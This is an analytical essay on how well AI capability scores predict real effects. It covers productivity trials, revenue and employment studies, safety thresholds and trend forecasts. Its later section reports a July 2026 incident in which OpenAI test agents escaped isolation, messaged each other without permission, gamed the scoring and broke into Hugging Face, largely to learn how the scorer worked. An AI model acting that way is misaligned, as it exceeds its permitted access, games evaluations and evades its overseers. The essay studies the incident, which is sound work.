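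Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The result is evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference.

There were signs of a modest benefit from AI. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages, and in a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The benefit seemed to depend on the task. When growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and the people with AI finished about six days sooner. When people were assembling DNA, the AI models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents.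 People with AI ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

METR found a clearer failure in software. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. For those tasks, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

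The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. They were free not to use the tools, so this misjudgement probably contributed to the slowdown. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues discuss, developers writing a very simple web server were 56% faster with AI. That experiment dates from 2023 or before, so the larger gain came with older AI. Its task was new and self-contained, whereas METR's developers knew their own code extremely well and had to meet high standards.

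We don't have good evidence on whether newer models would reverse the slowdown. METR published a follow-up in February 2026, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that METR warned of selection effects and called the results "very weak evidence". One possible selection effect is that developers who rely on AI refuse to join a trial that might forbid it, so the trial leaves out many of the people AI helps most.

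Both trials compared AI with no AI, rather than one model with another, so they can't show how much a better model would add. The best models have also improved a lot since 2025. But the trials show that a model can score high on benchmarks without helping its users much.

### Would one capability score have predicted these effects?

An analyst could have predicted some of these results from a capability index alone. She would have expected better models to do better on analytical tasks, and larger models to be more persuasive than smaller ones with the same post-training. She would probably also have expected translators to work faster with better models.

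She couldn't have predicted the size of the effects without knowing more. To convert a rise in the index into minutes saved, she would need to know how many minutes each point saved, and that number was about four times as high for slow translators as for fast ones. A rise in the index had roughly no effect on the quality of analytical work if a person wrote the final answer. In the persuasion study with message limits, the effect changed even though the index would not have.

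Knowing the task and the users might not have been enough to predict the effect either. Before METR's trial, Becker and colleagues gave economists and machine-learning researchers detailed information about the developers and their projects. The economists predicted that AI would cut task time by 39%, and the machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. Both groups had far more information than an index could provide, but AI increased task time. For a new combination of model, task and user, there may be no good substitute for running the trial.

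A narrower variable, the number of factual claims, predicted persuasion much better than the choice of model alone. In the later persuasion study, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. It is also consistent with the effect of the message limits, which cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, so the real cause could be something correlated with it. Even so, a company that wants to predict how persuasive its next model will be should probably count the model's claims before looking up its ECI.

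## Revenue, adoption and jobs: the observational evidence

Researchers can't randomly assign AI progress to economies, so they have to use records of what firms and workers did while the models improved to find out whether it has raised AI companies' revenue, increased software production or reduced young people's employment. Most of these records cover only a few years, when almost everything connected with AI was rising.

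### Why rising series correlate

If one quantity rises by 15 points a year and another grows tenfold a year, plotting the first against the logarithm of the second gives a straight line, whatever the quantities are. The logarithm of the second quantity also correlates perfectly with the number of birthdays a child has had, even though birthdays don't cause the growth.

Series without a steady trend can mislead us too. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. When they regressed one walk in a pair on the other, the usual test showed a significant relationship about three quarters of the time, instead of the expected 5%. These spurious regressions, as they called them, occur because a random walk that has drifted high tends to stay high for a while, so 50 successive values contain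 much less information than 50 independent ones.

A common remedy is differencing, which means comparing the changes in two series instead of their levels. Here is an invented example.

| Quarter | ECI | Change | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | | 1.0 | |
| 2 | 142 | +2 | 2.0 | ×2.0 |
| 3 | 147 | +5 | 3.2 | ×1.6 |
| 4 | 150 | +3 | 6.4 | ×2.0 |
| 5 | 155 | +5 | 10.2 | ×1.6 |

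Revenue grew about tenfold while the ECI rose 15 points, and the ECI's correlation with the logarithm of revenue is 0.98. But the correlation between changes in the two is −0.96, because revenue grew fastest when the models improved least.

### Tenfold for every 15 points

The AI Futures Project derived its rule by fitting the leading model developer's annualised revenue as an exponential function of the ECI. It also estimates that the ECI is rising by 15 points a year, and reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years. Anyone who knows these two growth rates can derive the rule by dividing one by the other, as with the birthdays. So the close fit is hardly any evidence that capability drives revenue.

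Comparing quarterly changes would be a better test, but it would need better data. The ECI rises by less than 4 points in a typical quarter, and Epoch's 90% interval for a record model extends about 3 points either way. The measured quarterly changes in the ECI might therefore be mostly error, which could hide a real relationship with revenue. The test would also have to allow for delays, since a business may take months to sign a contract after a better model comes out.

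She could compare companies instead, using an equation such as

log Rᵢₜ = aᵢ + gₜ + cEᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here Rᵢₜ is company i's revenue in month t, and Eᵢₜ is the ECI of the best model it sells. aᵢ covers lasting differences between companies, gₜ covers whatever affected all of them that month, and eᵢₜ is the error. If c is positive, companies earn more when their models improve relative to their rivals'.

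This would rule out the birthdays, but it wouldn't show whether better models increase total spending on AI. If customers simply move to whichever company has the best model, c will be large even if they spend no more in total. And if progress across the industry leads more people to pay for AI, that effect will be in gₜ, where the analyst can't separate it from the effects of advertising or a strong economy. Revenue also pays for training better models, so some of the correlation could come from revenue's effect on models.

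The rule will still predict revenue well if both trends continue, whatever connects them. The forecasters prefer it to a plain trend over time because it lets them allow for slower growth in data centres or for AI speeding up its own development. But in those cases, its accuracy depends on what connects the two trends. If the ECI's growth halved to 7.5 points a year, the rule would predict that revenue would grow about 3.2-fold (√10) a year, while the trend over time would still predict tenfold growth. As with Moore's and Wright's laws, we can't tell from past data which is right, because the ECI has kept close to its own trend.

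If capability drives revenue, revenue that has run ahead of the rule should later fall back towards it. Economists call series linked in this way cointegrated. They have tests for cointegration, but these work poorly on a few years of data from a handful of companies.

### From a better model to more code

Studies of software developers can trace how models affect results more closely, because developers' tools record nearly everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The chief measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and add to the product. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024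 to April 2026.

The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Many other things changed at the company in that time, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same month whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, which is about half of the total rise on a log scale.

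Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, one of which could easily be due to chance. He and his colleagues think these methods attribute some of AI's effect to general changes over time, which is plausible because AI was writing most of the company's code by the end.

Anthropic released three important models during the study, so the researchers tried to measure each one's effect. They also tested a made-up release date in August 2025, when none of the three came out, and found an effect as large as those of the real releases. AI use was rising every month, so any date would have appeared to have an effect. The study is therefore good evidence that using AI raised output, but it can't show how much of the increase came from better models.

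The company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer each month. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same period. Some of the increase replaced spending on Cursor, another tool, which the company was phasing out. Still, an AI company's revenue from a customer can grow much faster than the customer's output.

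### From more code to software people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the chain further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the year before, when fewer people could have been using such tools without the researchers knowing. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; tools that edit code alongside the developer; and tools that work on a task alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

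| Measure of output | Multiple of the expected level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that people can install, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links in the process. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and prepare the release, and AI had sped up these steps much less.

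They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that each is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, suppose that code and human checking each account for half the cost of a finished product. If the amount of checking stays the same, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code relative to the starting level, and the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

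The fall from 180% to 30% probably exaggerates the loss along the chain. The 180% is an average of each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% rise. If a colleague goes from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, though their combined total rises by only 11%. The figures for releases also come from a much smaller group, because the researchers had to leave out developers who hadn't released anything in the weeks before they adopted AI.

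The last link was the weakest. The researchers counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number had risen since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces but little in another. But total use of new apps in the three months after launch didn't increase. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

### Methods, products, adoption and diffusion

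Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more general version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing methods, such as a better way to train models, from developing products that use them. People and firms then adopt the products, and the technology diffuses through the economy as organisations change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around the motors, which took decades. If AI is similar, a big rise in the ECI may have little effect on productivity for years.

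Demirer and colleagues found that developers began adopting Claude Code much faster around the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. But adoption of OpenAI's Codex jumped in June after a product change, when OpenAI gave it access to the internet. If "AI progress" explains both jumps, the term has to cover product changes as well as better models.

Critics reply that sufficiently capable AI would shorten the later stages. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI system might write the software that connects it to a firm's records, or train staff to use it. A system that could do everything a remote employee does might require little reorganisation, since firms already know how to give work to remote employees.

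Something like this happened to code review at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is encouraging, though this measure would miss faults nobody had noticed yet.

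The results from GitHub are less favourable to the critics. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, so on a log scale releases rose 31% as much as commits. With all three generations of tools, they rose 25% as much. Better tools led to more releases, but the share of the gain in commits that carried through to releases did not grow. We therefore shouldn't assume that the later stages speed up whenever the models improve. This doesn't refute the critics, because they are mainly talking about systems that can do the whole job.

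### Turning progress into a number for each job

Economists who study employment usually can't see which workers use AI, so they give each occupation an exposure score. They then check whether employment has changed more in occupations with high scores.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published an early measure in 2018. They started with the rate of progress in several areas of AI, such as image recognition and translation. They linked each area to human abilities, and then used a US government database to find how much each occupation relied on those abilities. In outline,

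exposure of job k = Σⱼ wₖⱼ Σᵢ xⱼᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is progress in area i, xⱼᵢ is how closely that area relates to ability j, and wₖⱼ is how much job k depends on the ability. Because the formula includes progress, anyone using it has to decide how much progress in translation equals a given amount in image recognition. Felten and colleagues avoided this in their 2021 version by giving ten areas of AI equal weight, which removed the rate of progress from the measure.

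Most later measures leave it out too. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) rated whether a language model could at least halve the time each task in an occupation takes, with half credit if it would need extra software. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scores college majors by the jobs that each major's recent graduates held before language models became common, so that AI can't have affected the scores.

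A score that never changes can't measure progress over time. In the simplest studies, an economist fits

change in employment = a + b × exposure

to the period since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The slope b then includes everything that affected exposed jobs differently after that date. If models had stopped improving in 2023 but more firms had started using them each year, b could have kept growing in just the same way. So even a perfect study of this kind would show the effect of AI's arrival and spread, and not the effect of a rise in the ECI.

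Anthropic's Economic Index measures the share of Claude conversations that concern each occupation's tasks. This share changes over time, but it reflects how people use AI, which depends on prices and habits as well as on what the models can do.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known study of this kind. It combines records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose about 10% in the rest. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

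Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4% overall. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people had Claude do tasks rather than help with them. We would expect this if AI was replacing junior staff, and high interest rates explain it less easily.

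Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points, so some of the fall only reversed the earlier rise. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation had degrees halves the estimated loss, from 18% to 9%. The smaller estimate could mean that something else hurt graduates' jobs, or that AI is best at what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

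The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the ADP records, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In a large government survey, the relative fall over the same period was only 2.2 points, with an interval from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1.

### The case for remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains more of the decline in junior hiring than AI does. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely jobs that people can do from home, and the correlation between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work is 0.77. A manager can't easily supervise and teach a new graduate from a distance, so firms with remote staff may prefer experienced people.

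They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analysed exposure to AI and to remote work separately, the share of new hires going to junior workers had fallen by about 5 percentage points more in occupations where either exposure was two standard deviations higher. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

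Two causes this closely correlated are hard to separate. A correlation of 0.77 makes the standard error of each estimate about 1.6 times as large as if the causes were uncorrelated. If one cause is measured badly, its effect can also be wrongly attributed to the other. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result. They also compared similar firms and regions directly and found that those advertising more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of junior workers.

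The timing of the early decline in junior hiring also fits remote work better than AI. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. According to Employ America, only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023. Staff may have used ChatGPT without their employers' knowledge, but AI seems unlikely to have caused the first year and a half of the decline.

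Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted their estimate using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and the loss fell only from 18% to 15%. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires. The two teams used different data. Lambert and Schindler took their hires from online professional profiles and classified jobs by seniority, while the payroll study classified workers by age. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, and the gap in the payroll data kept growing after that. Remote work may well have started the decline and AI added to it later, but neither study provides a reliable way to divide the loss between them.

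The two causes may not be separate. Forked Lightning argues that remote work turned junior office jobs into written, self-contained tasks that AI could then do. If so, the same model would have eliminated fewer jobs if everyone had stayed in the office.

### Graduates and firms that buy AI

Young college graduates are more likely than other young people to work in jobs exposed to AI, so if AI were the main problem, we would expect them to have suffered more. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people with and without degrees, and concludes that AI probably isn't driving the weak job market. That conclusion is reasonable for young people in general, but a weak economy could have hurt both groups while AI also hurt some graduates, and the averages would hide AI's effect.

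The economist Joshua Mask studied pay, hours and employment among new workers. Temple University (2026) reports that he found lower earnings in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

Researchers don't need exposure scores if they can see which firms pay for AI. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the economist Anders Humlum cites a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp, a financial software company, and Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it.

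This counts against the idea that firms buy AI mainly to replace junior staff. But growing firms have more money to spend on AI and would probably have hired more people anyway. Even if AI caused the hiring, total employment could have fallen, because a firm that uses AI to win customers from its rivals may hire while the rivals cut jobs.

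## Capabilities as the cause of risk: thresholds and incidents

AI companies and governments have written safety rules based on the claim that capability causes risk. A developer has to add safeguards once its model can do certain things, or has taken a certain amount of computing to train, because the rule-makers expect that the model would otherwise do harm or help others do it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and the investigations give unusually detailed evidence of how the agents' capabilities contributed to the break-in.

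### What the thresholds measure

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI doesn't release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones.

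OpenAI applies these levels to three areas, with different consequences in each. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains, a High rating in biology and chemistry leads to tighter security and, before release, safeguards against misuse. A High rating in cybersecurity leads to both, and probably also to safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when OpenAI uses it widely in-house. A High rating in AI self-improvement leads only to tighter security. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside the framework, partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning, so there it limits how people use a model rather than what the model can do.

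The biology threshold is defined by a model's causal effect on people. A model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices make a known weapon, compared with what they could have done using the tools of 2021. Exam scores are only indirect evidence of this effect, as the laboratory trial with novices showed.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2024 used both specific abilities and a general level of capability. It required stricter security and limits on use if a model had a specific ability, such as significantly helping someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The general level determined when Anthropic had to test for such abilities. Anthropic had to test again once a model had about four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements.

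The European Union's AI Act uses an input, training computation, to infer a model's capabilities. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, though it may argue that its model is an exception.

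A compute threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, then after two years a developer can match a model that took 10²⁵ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁴. If the rate is tenfold a year, 10²³ is enough. A fixed threshold will therefore miss more and more models whose capabilities would once have required enough compute to exceed it.

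A general threshold, though, can catch a model whose dangerous ability nobody thought to test for. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework covers only harms that someone has named and can measure. OpenAI adopted a general threshold after the July incident. It now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, whenever the model uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training that rewards success). But nobody can tell from this threshold which harm to guard against.

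A company may also have to act before it knows whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in its coming model Astra, based on its own tests and experts' judgement. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it gave Astra's possible Critical rating and the July incident as separate reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training.

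These rules assume only that some abilities are dangerous without safeguards. That is a much weaker claim, and easier to defend, than saying capability alone is enough for harm, in which case safeguards would be pointless. It also makes sense to measure what a model can do rather than what it usually does, because someone who steals a model or gets around its filters gets its abilities without the developer's restrictions.

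### Safety scores that rise with capability

Companies can also measure safety directly, with benchmarks for truthfulness, bias or resistance to harmful requests. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested whether such benchmarks measure anything separate from capability. They gave each of dozens of models a capability score, the first principal component of its results on ordinary benchmarks, and checked how closely safety scores correlated with it.

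Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both the capability score and training compute, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, didn't rise with capability in the same way. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. They proposed that safety researchers pursue goals "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements".

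The correlation is a good reason to doubt that a higher TruthfulQA score reflects special work on safety, but it doesn't show that capability produced the higher score. Later models may have had more safety training as well as more compute. A truthfulness test also contains questions of fact, so it may partly measure the same knowledge as capability tests. And if capability does improve safety in some respect, the improvement is real even if nobody worked on it separately, as when a self-driving car gets better at seeing pedestrians.

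Danger doesn't follow from capability alone either. As a simplified model, suppose that

expected incidents = N × p × q

Here N is the number of times people run a model, p is the share of runs in which it attempts something harmful, and q is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Capability mainly affects q, which also depends on the safeguards around the model. The share p reflects the model's disposition to act.

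| | Runs (N) | Attempts (p) | Success (q) | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10,000 | 2% | 10% | 20 |
| New model | 10,000 | 0.5% | 40% | 20 |
| New model, used more | 50,000 | 0.5% | 40% | 100 |

A safety test that counts attempts would show a fourfold improvement in the new model, while a capability test might show that the model had become four times as dangerous. The number of incidents would stay the same until the company decided to run more agents.

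METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses a similar division, assessing agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by their means, motive and opportunity. Means are what the agents could do, motive is whether they might try, and opportunity is whether an attempt could get past the safeguards. METR judged that the agents plausibly had all three for a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. They didn't have the means to make one highly robust.

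### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without the internet, but about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. The attack compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

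OpenAI conducted its own investigation of the incident. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research also spent six days at the company and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Together, the two investigations identified five kinds of conditions.

| Condition | What the investigators found |
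|---|---|
| Task | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some agents could keep working for days |
| Permissions | The agents ran without the cybersecurity filters and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products |
| Isolation | Separate agents shared an internal software service that could itself reach the internet |
| Monitoring | OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning didn't cover these tests, and staff had missed earlier signs |
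| Model behaviour | Agents cheated, rarely gave up, contacted each other without permission and adopted each other's goals |

Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Difficulty in general could explain some of this, since agents also spent longer on hard tasks. But Wijk and colleagues report an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which left many agents with no honest way to succeed.

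A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong concluded that ExploitGym was a significant cause in its own right and that OpenAI should retire it. Retiring it would probably have prevented this break-in, but perhaps not a similar one, because the same behavior had appeared earlier in ordinary work. On 8 May an agent in training needed online files it couldn't reach to complete a spreadsheet, and it tried to break into the same software service to get them.

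### What would have prevented it

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team noticed the agents' messages and their access to the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the agents' activity crashed the software service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the known flaws and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again by another route.

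If OpenAI hadn't resumed the tests, those agents couldn't have attacked Hugging Face four days later. This claim requires almost no assumptions about the models. Fixing one flaw at a time clearly wasn't enough. Cutting off the agents' access to the shared service would have removed both their meeting place and their main route out. OpenAI cut off that access on 20 July.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert doesn't guarantee a response, as the decision of 27 June shows. The monitoring would have prevented the breach only if the people on call had also stopped the tests.

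OpenAI also tested what effect its product safeguards would have had. A model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and instructions from OpenAI's products. This is the best evidence that a model's disposition can change while the model itself stays the same. But the experiments were preliminary, and "could fall" may describe the most favourable case. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and by 25 July it had stopped running the model mainly responsible.

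The simple formula for expected incidents assumes that runs are independent. These weren't, because one agent found working login details for Hugging Face and posted them for all the others. So we can't conclude that a hundredth of the attempts would have produced seven attackers instead of 700. Perhaps no agent would have found the login details, or perhaps one would have, and that might have been enough.

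The agents also kept going because they were wrong about how they would be scored. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a flag, a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into the target program. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and finished.

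Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. If the classifications are roughly right, an accurate description of the scoring would have prevented much of the attack. It would also have ruined the test, because agents could have passed without showing any skill.

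Several changes might each have been enough to prevent the break-in, so assigning each cause a percentage share makes no more sense here than it did for compute and algorithms. It is more useful to ask which change would have been easiest and most reliable. By that standard, pausing the tests on 27 June looks much better than waiting for models that never cheat.

### What greater capability adds

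Greater model capability is a large part of why the incident happened in 2026 and not in 2023. Older models couldn't have found so many unknown flaws in professional software or kept up an attack for days.

Capability is a poor explanation for why the incident involved some uses of the models and not others. Customers were using GPT-5.6 Sol at the same time, and OpenAI found no effect on its products. Their use differed in tasks, permissions and safeguards. OpenAI also started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and the 1,200 on the message board were at most about one in eight of them. Some of the rest may have run on weaker models, but others probably just had a task they could solve.

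The difference between ability and disposition is even clearer in the events on the message board. On 11 July, the share of agents there taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, after one of them showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The agents had new information and new requests from other agents, but nobody had retrained the models that morning. A few agents read the same messages and refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

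The ability that mattered also came partly from agents working as a group. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. A benchmark that tests one agent at a time wouldn't measure what agents can do together.

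"More capable" also leaves out how the models improved. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares depend partly on how many agents OpenAI ran with each model, so they don't prove that the research model was more inclined to attack. But the two models were similar in scale, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be especially persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that agents had probed their surroundings for shortcuts more often as training went on. Some of these shortcuts had earned rewards, which reinforced the habit.

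Persistence helps a model finish long tasks, so this training probably raised both its capability and its tendency to look for forbidden workarounds. Another developer might reach the same capability by training a larger model, or by rewarding agents that stop and report a broken task. The effect of raising capability on risk therefore depends on how it is raised, which makes it an ambiguous intervention, like lowering total cholesterol.

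### Is capability the common cause?

People who blame capability can point out that OpenAI wasn't alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had similar incidents in which agents escaped from test environments to cheat. METR's risk report documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The companies have different staff, software and security teams, but all have very capable models.

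The developers have other things in common too. They reward models for completing tasks, give agents tools and long working times, and sometimes test dangerous abilities with safeguards switched off. Any of these could be the common cause of the incidents. A list of incidents also leaves out the occasions when equally capable models behaved well, which we need for comparison.

Naming capability as the cause of a single incident is as unhelpful as naming oxygen as the cause of a fire, even though every fire needs oxygen. But capability does help explain the trend, because models keep improving, while the amount of oxygen in the air stays the same. If oxygen levels rose every year, fire investigators would have to mention it, and builders would have to change how they build.

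METR's assessment from early 2026 supports this reply. If agents plausibly already had motive and opportunity, and lacked only the means for a robust rogue deployment, greater ability would increase the risk even if nothing else changed. METR expected this to happen within months. Here "capability raises risk" is a well-defined claim, because it specifies the ability and holds the other conditions fixed. Companies can still weaken this effect by changing those conditions, for example with better isolation.

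Almost all the evidence for how much each condition matters comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its test environment. The independent investigation didn't cover how effective the safeguards were or how the behaviour arose in training. Critics on LessWrong complained that the investigators apparently couldn't run ablation experiments, which remove one condition at a time to see what changes.

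Researchers could run such experiments in a sealed copy of the test environment. They could first use only solvable tasks, then give each agent its own software service, then restore the original conditions and test a weaker model or a version from before the persistence training. If the weaker model tried to break out just as often but failed, capability would explain why the attack succeeded but not why it was attempted. The model behind most of the attack would be the most informative to test, but OpenAI has deactivated it and told METR that even its own researchers can't use it.

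## Forecasts from trends and forecasts from causes

Anyone who prepares safeguards for next year's AI models has to guess what those models will be able to do. One method is trend extrapolation, which continues a past curve without modelling what produced it. The other is causal modelling, in which a forecaster estimates how chips, researchers and AI's own help with research affect capability, predicts how much of each there will be, and calculates the resulting capability. The two forecasts can agree for years and then differ greatly when one of the causes changes.

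### How the trends performed

METR's original report on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), contains a forecast that we can now check. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every 218 days. At that pace, models would reach a horizon of one month of work (about 167 hours) after eight more doublings, 4.8 years after o1's release.

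Following the same line for only fourteen months, to February 2026, gives a horizon of 2.5 hours. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, and even the bottom of the estimate's interval was 5 hours. METR had also suggested a faster doubling time of three to five months, based on a few recent models. That gives a range of 4.5 to 16.5 hours for February 2026, which includes the 12-hour estimate. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its set of tasks since the forecast.

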